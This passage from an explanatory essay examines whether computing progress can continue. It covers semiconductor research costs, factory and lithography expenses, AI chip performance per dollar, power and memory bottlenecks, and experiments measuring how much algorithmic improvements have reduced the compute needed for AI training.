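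Guzey and colleagues also doubt the 18-fold figure itself. Starting from the 8-fold estimate, they suppose that half of semiconductor research now concerns other products, such as solar cells and sensors, that the average researcher has a quarter as many ideas because talented people left for software, and that ageing companies make research twice as slow. With all three corrections, the industry needed only half as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. They offer this result to show that factors nobody has measured could overturn the estimate, not because they believe it.

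In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and his co-authors said that ideas have no natural unit, so they ask only whether exponential growth is getting harder to sustain. They also asked whether anyone really believes that the same effective number of researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and in 2005.

This answer is enough for forecasts of feasibility, because the argument from doubling depends on exponential growth. The corrections for talent and bureaucracy also matter less here than in a debate about ideas, because the next doubling still costs more even if the industry needs more people only because its best engineers went to software companies.

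### Factories and printing machines

A new manufacturing process also needs a new or rebuilt factory. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, report that the cost of a leading-edge factory rose 11% a year over 25 years, or 13% a year with the cost of developing the process. At 13%, costs double about every six years. (Engineers joke about a "second law" under which they double every four.)

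An industry association put the cost of a next-generation factory at about $7 billion in 2017. In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, which its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said would probably mean four or more new plants (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). That averages at most $25 billion per plant, though the plants differ in size and some will package chips instead of making them.

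Most of the increase comes from lithography, the step that uses light to print the circuit pattern onto the silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Early models cost €100 million to €120 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (2026). The newer "High-NA" machines print finer lines because their optics collect light from a wider angle. Sales figures for the first half of 2026 in ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* work out to an average of €231 million for a standard machine and €396 million for a High-NA machine.

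Part of the higher price pays for speed. Standard machines that cost roughly €140 million to €170 million handled 160 to 170 wafers (the silicon discs on which a factory makes many chips at once) an hour, and the current model handles 220. If most of the machines sold this year were that model, the price per wafer of hourly capacity rose only from about €0.9 million to a little over €1 million. The machines have therefore made it much more expensive to enter the business without adding much to the cost of printing each chip.

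That favours companies with enough customers to keep the machines busy. Thompson and Spanuth counted 25 manufacturers with a leading-edge factory in 2002–2003 and four by 2014–2016, and one of those four then gave up on the next process. The consultancy Simon-Kucher counts about a dozen in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. The early counts differ, presumably because the two sources define "leading edge" differently.

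The surviving manufacturers could afford the rising costs because they took over the customers of the companies that left. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that fixed costs grew 13% a year while the market grew only 5%, but the average survivor's share of the market grew 14%. That share can't keep growing once there are no competitors left to displace. They calculated that if the trends continued, by some point between 2026 and 2032 the market would support only one manufacturer, and a single factory for each new process would cost as much as the industry's yearly revenue. They meant this as proof that the trends could not continue, and expected manufacturers to introduce new processes much less often.

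### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Transistors get cheaper only if their density rises by a larger factor than the price of a wafer does. The website Live in the Future has estimated both for TSMC's processes. The last row below combines the site's density figures with a lower wafer price.

| Process | Year | Price of a wafer | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,000 | $11.30 |
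| 28 nm | 2011 | $3,000 | $2.77 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | $20,000 | $0.97 |
| 2 nm, high price | 2025 | $30,000 | $1.18 |
| 2 nm, low price | 2025 | $22,000–24,000 | $0.87–0.95 |

On these estimates, the cost of a transistor halved about every three and a half years until 2011, and about every seven years from then until 2022. Whether it has kept falling depends on the price of a 2-nanometre wafer, which TSMC doesn't publish. The 2-nanometre process is about 23% denser than its predecessor, so its transistors are cheaper if a wafer costs less than about $24,600. *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* (Sims) relayed a reported price of $30,000. Four months later, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cited a report of a much smaller increase. Simon-Kucher uses the $30,000 figure and concludes that the long fall in cost has reversed,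 but the lower price would mean that the fall had only slowed.

3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* puts the last reduction in cost per transistor much earlier, at the 28-nanometre process. The difference may come from the table's density figures, which seem to describe logic circuits packed as tightly as the process allows. The table's source gives 171 million transistors per square millimetre for the 5-nanometre process, whereas NVIDIA's Blackwell, made on a slightly newer one, has about 130 million. Real chips contain a lot of cache, which has nearly stopped shrinking, so their cost per transistor has fallen more slowly than the table suggests.

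All these figures are also prices, so they include TSMC's profit. Its gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so production costs were only about a third of what customers paid. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports that the margin then slipped as shipments of 2-nanometre chips grew. A competitor that accepted a lower margin could give buyers a one-time cut in transistor prices without any technical progress.

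TSMC's next full generation, A14, is due in 2028, about three years after the 2-nanometre process. TSMC expects it to raise density by nearly 20%. At that pace, density would double in about 11 years. *The end of Moore's Law?*, Kressel's essay for the OECD, reports a similar industry forecast of one doubling in ten years. A14 should also use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, or perform 1.3 to 1.4 times as many operations per joule. Data centres pay for electricity and cooling, so they may well buy chips made with the new process even if the transistors are no cheaper.

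### The forecast as a timetable

A new process needs a better printing machine, light-sensitive coatings, masks that carry the circuit pattern, measuring instruments and design software, all at about the same time. A supplier that finishes two years early has nobody to sell to, and one that finishes late can hold up everyone else. For many years the companies solved this problem with a shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which set out what each part of the process had to achieve and by when.

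Companies used Moore's law as a shared schedule. Each invested because it expected the others to be ready on time, and those investments kept the schedule realistic. A company that planned for slower progress risked losing its customers to one that kept up. The forecast therefore helped bring about the progress it predicted, as Lu's account of Moore's law also suggests.

The roadmap could keep the doublings coming only where engineers had some way of meeting its targets. Clock speeds, for example, stopped rising while the roadmap was still in use. A target can also fail when companies no longer profit from meeting it, or when their customers stop wanting the same thing. According to Thompson and Spanuth, the roadmap's final report acknowledged that shrinking transistors should no longer determine design for every purpose, and that requirements should come from particular applications.

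The remaining manufacturers no longer follow the same timetable. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel already uses High-NA machines for some layers of a processor in mass production. TSMC will wait until 2030, when Wei expects the cost to suit mass production, according to Zhang's *台积电法说会* (2026). The largest manufacturer is holding off on a machine that already works, which suggests that cost can slow progress well before physical limits stop it.

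TSMC now plans its factories mainly from what customers tell it. Wei believes each customer is honest about its own needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every company plans to win. TSMC therefore checks how far its customers' customers have got in building their data centres.

The old trend was steady partly because companies chose a schedule and could afford to keep to it. Its steadiness is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and it is little help in judging how fast they would progress without a schedule.

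### Who pays for general progress

For decades, sales of general-purpose processors paid for the development of better ones, which attracted more buyers. Thompson and Spanuth argue that this cycle has reversed, because slower progress makes specialised chips more attractive.

A specialised chip does one kind of calculation very well, but designing it costs a lot, about $80 million on a leading-edge process in 2018. Suppose it is twice as fast as a CPU. When CPUs improved by 48% a year, they caught up in less than two years. At 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, catching up takes nine. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a buyer would need before specialising paid off:

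| Speed advantage over a CPU | CPUs improve 48% a year | CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |

As large users switch to specialised chips, fewer buyers are left to pay for better CPUs. Those who remain also replace their machines less often. American smartphone owners kept a phone for 23 months on average in 2014 and 31 months in 2018. With less money coming in, progress slows further and more users leave. Work that suits specialised chips, such as AI, moves into a "fast lane", while databases and small research projects remain in a slow one.

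Thompson and Spanuth were right that AI would move to specialised chips, but those chips have brought in a lot of money. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, provided 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 21% for smartphones (Zheng, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC expects its revenue to grow about 44% this year, well above the 5% market growth in Thompson and Spanuth's calculation. It plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about a third of what Intel spent on research and factories in a decade. Analysts expect it to invest $75 billion or more in 2027.

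CPUs benefit too, because TSMC makes them with the same advanced processes as AI chips. Although chip design has become specialised, AI companies now help pay for manufacturing processes that everyone uses. They also compete with other customers for the factories' output. Wei said that rising component prices were hurting consumer products, and higher prices also make it harder to put a powerful AI system in a cheap phone.

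So far, more spending has increased production more reliably than it has sped up progress. TSMC is adding 3-nanometre factories as well as newer ones, and its A14 process will be only about 20% denser despite the company's record budget. But TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a process, build the capacity and reach full production, so most of what the AI boom paid for has not yet come to market.

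### If AI spending levels off

Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he doesn't rule out a dip before then. Forecasters disagree about what would happen to hardware if spending on AI chips then stopped growing.

Some expect gains in operations per dollar to nearly stop. They argue that progress has needed an exponentially growing research budget and that AI chip sales will fund most of it, so a plateau in those sales would remove the cause of the trend. Others expect operations per dollar to keep improving at roughly the old pace, because the trend has continued through several changes in the underlying technology and experts could rarely predict what would sustain it next. Savings could come from chip packaging, lower profit margins or the parts of a data centre outside the chips. Phones and wider use of AI might also keep research budgets growing.

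The estimates of Bloom and colleagues point to something in between. If research effort must double for every five doublings of the transistor count N, the growth rate is proportional to effort divided by N^0.2. This has the form of a model that Jones proposed in 1995, in which constant effort brings ever slower growth. Starting from one doubling every two years and holding effort constant gives

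N(t) = (1 + 0.069t)^5,

with N measured relative to its starting value and t in years. The first doubling then takes a little over two years and the tenth more than seven. A thousandfold gain takes 43 years instead of 20. With the 8-fold estimate of the rise in research effort, it takes about 34.

So progress would slow under a level research budget, but it would not come close to stopping for at least the first decade or two. The slowdown would still delay a system that depends on hardware alone by a decade or more, unless savings elsewhere made up the difference. The model has never been properly tested, because research effort rose throughout the period it describes.

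It also leaves out the cost of equipping factories. Each new process needs expensive new equipment, and in a flat market manufacturers would have no extra sales over which to spread that cost, so they would probably keep each process in production longer. TSMC already expects its 2-nanometre process to last longer than its 3-nanometre process, and A14 to last longer still.

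## What AI chips have gained since 2016, by price and datasheet

Companies that build AI systems buy finished chips, so the amount of arithmetic they get per dollar matters more to them than the cost of a transistor. In 2026, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, based on the chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025.

### What a dollar buys

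The study covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total rated performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sold more count for more. A chip's performance is its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long gives the same score, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself count as progress.

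A dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 of these bit-operations a second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 in late 2025. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from NVIDIA's Hopper chips to Blackwell. The GB200 and GB300, both Blackwell chips, went from none of the spending in mid-2024 to 79% at the end of 2025. The H100, a Hopper chip, provided only about 25% more performance per dollar at the end of the period than at the start, because of a lower price and inflation.

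So the three years contain only one change of generation. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years, but it comes from resampling the same 12 quarters and doesn't reflect the possibility that the next generation will be a smaller step. The first and last quarters alone imply growth of about 40% a year. Epoch AI puts the doubling time since the early 2010s at about 2.5 years, which is outside the study's interval. Progress may have sped up, or the study may have ended just after a jump. For a system that needs ten doublings, the wait would be 17 years at the study's rate and 25 years at the longer-term rate.

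NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years. This estimate rests on two products from one company. The gain would rise to about 150-fold if we counted operations without adjusting for the size of the numbers, which is 4 bits for the GB300 and 16 for the P100.

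Some published comparisons seem to mix number formats in this way. According to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, the H100 provides 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, at six times the price. This roughly fits the datasheets if the H100 runs at 8 bits and the P100 at 16. With both at 16 bits, the gain per dollar is about eightfold.

### What the price and the peak leave out

Peak figures describe a chip that never waits for data. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of chip performance to 111 test runs of one language model on NVIDIA chips. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. Software can raise such percentages without changing the datasheet. In his 2023 talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, showed that new software had made existing A100 chips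 up to 2.5 times as fast on a standard training test over two and a half years.

Prices include the seller's margin. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the components of AI chips from the four largest American designers cost $52 billion in 2025. The chips in the price study sold for about $196 billion that year. The two samples differ slightly, and the rest of the money also pays for design and software. Still, lower margins could produce a large one-time gain in performance per dollar without any improvement in the chips.

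Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so the study prices their chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. At that price, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300. An outside customer would probably pay more and so see a smaller advantage. None of these prices include the servers, networks and buildings that the chips need.

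### Speed and energy efficiency

Epoch AI estimates speed and energy efficiency from a separate database, which is built mainly from manufacturers' datasheets and now covers more than 180 AI chips. The estimates for 16-bit speed and energy efficiency date from 2024, and the one for 16-bit speed comes from *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024).

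| Quantity | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, weighted by sales | 49% | 1.7 years | 24 chips, 2023–2025 |
| Performance per dollar, across generations | 32% | 2.5 years | Since the early 2010s |
| Machine-learning speed per chip | 60% | 1.5 years | Since 2015 |
| Speed per chip at 16 bits | 36% | 2.3 years | Hardware database, 2024 |
| Operations per joule, leading chips | 40% | 2 years | Hardware database, 2024 |

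The 36% and 60% figures for speed per chip seem to differ mainly because the first holds the number format fixed. Rahman treats shorter formats and matrix circuits as additional improvements, while the 60% probably includes them. Even the fixed-format figure is uncertain, since another Epoch AI estimate from the same database, the 20% a year quoted earlier, is much lower. The most likely reason is that the two estimates use different chips and formats.

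Speed per chip can also rise because the chip is bigger, costs more or uses more power, which doesn't help a buyer whose budget or power supply is fixed. Operations per joule are more relevant for a machine that has to shrink. Epoch AI found that the most efficient design in 2024 was Meta's in-house MTIA chip, at up to 2.1 × 10^12 operations per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10^12 for the H100. NVIDIA's B200 of 2024 performs about three times as many operations per joule as its A100 of 2020. That is a doubling every two and a half years, a little slower than the trend of 40% a year.

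Energy efficiency and performance per dollar have risen at similar rates over the long run, so a dollar's worth of AI chips draws about as many watts as it used to. A company that doubles its spending on chips therefore needs roughly twice the electricity, even though the new chips are more efficient.

### Where the gains came from

Dally's 2023 talk broke down a thousandfold gain in the speed at which a single NVIDIA chip can run models, starting from the K20X of 2012. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to the B200 and put the gain at 5,000-fold. The factors multiply:

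| Cause | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to B200 | Doublings to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 | 5.0 |
| Specialised instructions and matrix units | 12.5 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| More silicon | – | 2 | 1.0 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | 12.2 |

The two columns differ by the gain from a single generation, from the H100 to the B200, in which rated speed rose about fivefold. Halving the number of bits used for each number doubled the speed, and joining two dies doubled it again. The better manufacturing process raised it by a factor of only 1.2.

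The table doesn't list power, but it can be calculated from Dally's totals. Speed rose 5,000-fold and energy efficiency 1,250-fold, so the newest chip draws about four times as much power as the oldest. Two of the 12 doublings in speed therefore came with a matching rise in power use. This matters little in a data centre with a good supply and a cooling system, but a phone can't use a gain that requires so much more power.

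Matrix units helped because an ordinary processor uses most of its energy preparing to do arithmetic. Before it can multiply two numbers, it must fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. In Dally's figures, which come from an old manufacturing process, this overhead takes about 30 picojoules, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used to multiply and add a pair of 16-bit numbers. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers needs this overhead only once for many operations. With the best of these instructions, the overhead falls to 16% of the energy used for arithmetic.

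Most of that gain has already been made. Reducing the overhead from 2,000% to 16% cuts the energy per operation about 18-fold, but removing the remaining overhead entirely would save only another 14%.

Sparsity is the least dependable item in the table because it speeds up only models pruned so that at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The chip can then skip the zeros and finish in half the time. NVIDIA counts the skipped operations in its headline figure, so the 2024 chart lists the B200 at 20,000 trillion operations a second, twice the rate without sparsity.

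Without number formats and sparsity, the gain over the 12 years was 75-fold, a doubling every 1.9 years. Without the matrix units as well, it was sixfold, or one doubling in more than four and a half years. The split is NVIDIA's own and somewhat artificial, because the company could build large matrix units only after smaller transistors had made room for them. Still, even a company with every reason to advertise its progress attributes little of it directly to better manufacturing. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's account of the 2023 talk, calls this a huge change from the days of Moore's law. (The "law" in the title, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the thousandfold gain itself.)

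### Why the move from 32 bits to 4 can't be repeated

The work of multiplying two numbers digit by digit grows roughly with the square of their length, because every digit of one must be combined with every digit of the other. In Dally's 2023 figures for whole numbers, a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2, about a sixteenth as much. The 8-bit circuit is also a twelfth of the size, so more of these circuits fit on a die.

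Chips went from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit, halving the length three times. Only two more halvings are possible, because they would reduce numbers to 1 bit, which can distinguish only two values. By the rule of thumb that halving the length doubles the speed, those two halvings would make chips 4 times as fast, but this would help only if models still worked with 1-bit numbers.

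Four bits can represent only 16 values. If those are the whole numbers from 0 to 15, then 1.5 has to be rounded to 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Spacing the values evenly on a logarithmic scale reduces the worst error to 9%. Engineers can also give each small group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, so that one unusually large number reduces precision only within its group. 4-bit models work only because of such methods. Epoch AI's overview concludes that there is little or no room to reduce precision further.

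If the NVIDIA trend continued for another 12 years, it would bring a further 4,800-fold gain. If number formats contributed nothing more, the gain would be 150-fold, and if the savings from matrix units and sparsity couldn't be repeated either, it would be only sixfold.

An estimate of sixfold is probably too low, since it assumes that engineers will find nothing new. In 2024 Dally expected another tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and movement of data. NVIDIA had already built a test circuit that performed 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt at 4 bits, compared with 9 trillion for the H100 at 8 bits. But the test circuit measured only 0.15 square millimetres and reached that efficiency at a very low voltage, on matrices that were half zeros. A full-size chip also has to supply thousands of such circuits with data from memory. Even a tenfold gain would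 be 3.3 doublings, about the same as the increase in operations per joule over seven years.

### Bigger budgets and bigger machines

The compute used to train leading AI systems has grown much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, growing 5-fold a year. Spending has risen 3.5-fold a year, which accounts for 1.8 doublings of compute annually, while better performance per dollar accounts for 0.6. Measured in doublings, about three quarters of the growth has therefore come from larger budgets.

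OpenAI's data centres tripled their power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while their computing power grew around fourfold a year. More electricity therefore accounts for nearly four fifths of the doublings in computing power.

Across the whole market, the split between bigger budgets and better chips varies so much from year to year that measuring it in 2024 or 2025 alone would be misleading. In the price study's data, spending on AI chips tripled in 2024 while performance per dollar rose 23%. In 2025 spending rose 63% and performance per dollar rose 91%, so better chips contributed more than bigger budgets that year.

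The argument from doubling is about a system of fixed computing power, and such a system has become smaller and cheaper. On Epoch AI's bit-adjusted measure, 264 GB300 chips match 1,000 H100s. They fill four racks and cost about a third of what the H100s cost in early 2023. But companies have kept building larger machines. In a survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs and hardware costs both doubled every year.

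The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The largest sites draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. Efficiency gains made data centres this large affordable, but the gap between the leading systems and a desktop computer has widened every year.

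### Running agents

A chip's arithmetic speed is often a poor guide to how well it runs AI agents. An agent works in many steps, and the text from each step becomes part of the input to the next, so the key-value cache held in memory keeps growing. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, when each request has 8,000 tokens of input. At 128,000 tokens of input, the estimate falls to 500 million, a 40-fold drop for a 16-fold longer input.

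The GB300 shows how a datasheet can mislead. A rack of 72 performs 50% more 4-bit operations than a rack of 72 GB200s and has 54% more memory, but its memory bandwidth is the same. The price study's figures imply that a GB300 costs about 13% more, so its 4-bit performance per dollar is 32% higher and its memory bandwidth per dollar is 12% lower. A buyer whose work depends on bandwidth would gain only if the extra memory let the rack serve more users at once.

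Epoch AI's index of inference performance, presented in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), allows for this. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) uses the index and reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include the purchase of more chips, so neither measures efficiency. Their ratio comes closer. It implies that a given amount of arithmetic capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

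Extending that ratio into the future would be rash, because the extra gain stops once designers relieve the memory bottleneck and arithmetic becomes the limit again. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that the world's arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and it expected the capacity to run a fixed model to grow at the slower of the two rates. Its estimate did not treat the links between chips separately, which may explain part of the difference.

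Sellers report even larger gains for agents. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) says that NVIDIA measured up to 30 times as much output per megawatt from a rack of its new Rubin chips as from a rack of GB300s on recorded coding tasks. A Rubin chip's peak 4-bit speed is only about 3.3 times that of a GB300, so most of the gain must come from memory, links, software and the choice of conditions. The 30-fold figure is a best case, and a buyer with shorter inputs or less demanding speed targets should expect a smaller gain.

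### Power, memory and packaging

Chip supply and electricity also limit who can benefit from better chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. A million 1,000-watt chips therefore need about two gigawatts. Since watts per dollar have stayed flat, a budget that grows 3.5-fold a year soon requires more power than the grid can supply, and a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build.

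The supply of parts has been at least as tight. An AI chip needs logic dies, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and an advanced package, in which a thin layer of silicon wiring connects the two. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's supply of both the memory and the packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. These companies could outbid phone makers for more logic dies, but they had hardly anyone left to outbid for memory and packaging, so AI chip output could grow only as fast as suppliers of those two parts added capacity.

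Packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, until TSMC expanded capacity. Memory then became the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI, in its components explorer, expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers. NVIDIA (2026) calls this memory the fastest, most expensive and "most contested" kind in a data centre. Advanced logic may become the next bottleneck as Rubin and other new AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

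Memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion rise in spending on components in 2025. Each generation of chips also carries more memory. The B300, the Blackwell Ultra chip in GB300 systems, has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the H200. While the shortage lasts, a cheaper or denser logic die can do little to lower the price of an AI chip, because logic makes up only about 13% of its component cost.

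## Experiments on how much better algorithms save

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance, such as a score on an image test or a prediction error on a body of text, and comparing the compute that old and new methods need to reach it. If the old method takes 10^20 FLOP and the new one takes 10^19, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

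Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared later networks with AlexNet, which set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Their copy of AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test. They trained the later networks to the same accuracy and counted the operations required. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet, which means that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months, the figure Lu and Cotra later used. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

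EfficientNet saved computation mostly by learning faster. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass.

The result depends on some small choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for how strongly a network adjusts its parameters during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold. A gain four times smaller would have been no better than Moore's law.

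Measured progress was faster on other tasks. The compute needed for a fixed quality of machine translation fell 61-fold in three years. The compute needed for a fixed level of play fell eightfold in a year for Go and fivefold in two months for the video game Dota 2, but in both games a single team was reworking its own system.

The method can't measure progress towards an ability that no system has yet reached. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2010 would have needed to match AlexNet, so the 44-fold gain leaves out the advance made by AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought their figure was probably too low.

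### Language models, 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain for language models statistically. They collected results for 231 models on three standard bodies of text and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data both become more effective every year:

loss = floor + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the publication date. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate a + b. In the preferred version, efficiency doubled every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or grew about 2.7-fold a year, which most people round to 3.

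At this pace, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be roughly 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They also said their results did not show that a very small model trained with every modern method could match a much larger one.

Compute rose over time in their data, so it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. The formula also assumes that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the paper's lead author concedes that this assumption was clearly false and cites a critic's calculation that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

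### Taking a modern model apart

If algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient, researchers should be able to identify the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) using ablation experiments, in which researchers swap one part of a working model for an older version and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. They used a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters.

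| Newer part | Older part | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary codes for a token's position | Sinusoidal codes | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a formula inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

Even these modest gains don't multiply together. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four old parts at once (all but the rule for adjusting parameters), efficiency fell 1.33-fold, far less than the 3.55-fold loss they would have predicted by multiplying the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T. Replacing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each invention contributed.

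They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer can relate every token directly to the earlier ones. Switching from the LSTM to the modern Transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Other studies suggest savings of about 2-fold from mixture of experts (the design that lets Mixtral use only part of its parameters for each token), 3-fold from better data and 1.6-fold from better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these four savings come to 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

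### An advantage that grows with the training run

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by varying model size. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to each type. Reducible error fell with training compute C as C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM.

The small difference between the exponents matters more as compute grows. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4 without any new invention. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a reducible error of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2017, it is about 77-fold.

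With ordinary algorithms, too, the saving from a better method grows with the size of the problem. A simple method of sorting n items takes about n² steps and a good one about n × log2(n). The good method is 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for a million.

One other improvement also mattered more at large scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule, named after its lead author Kaplan, for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. It put too much of the budget into the model, partly because the experiments behind it were small. The Chinchilla rule corrected this in 2022 by increasing model size and training text at about the same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable training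 run in 2023.

At that 2023 scale, the gains they can explain since 2012 are:

| Source | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, better tokens, many small inventions or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, so the calculation extends a fitted line across five orders of magnitude. If the fit is held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, changing the gap between the exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives a total between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. According to Epoch AI, an earlier version of the study gave more than 20,000-fold at 10^23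 FLOP, while the revised exponents imply roughly 6,500-fold at that scale.

So the total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The finding that a few changes account for most of it is more reliable, because it held in every variation the researchers tried. But few people have studied how LSTMs scale, and better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap.

### What a smooth doubling time hides

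Suppose a developer builds a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and invents nothing new. The developer's algorithmic efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with the compute budget. If mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale, there is no growth relative to an ordinary Transformer. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with an ordinary Transformer shows whether this year's methods are better than last year's.

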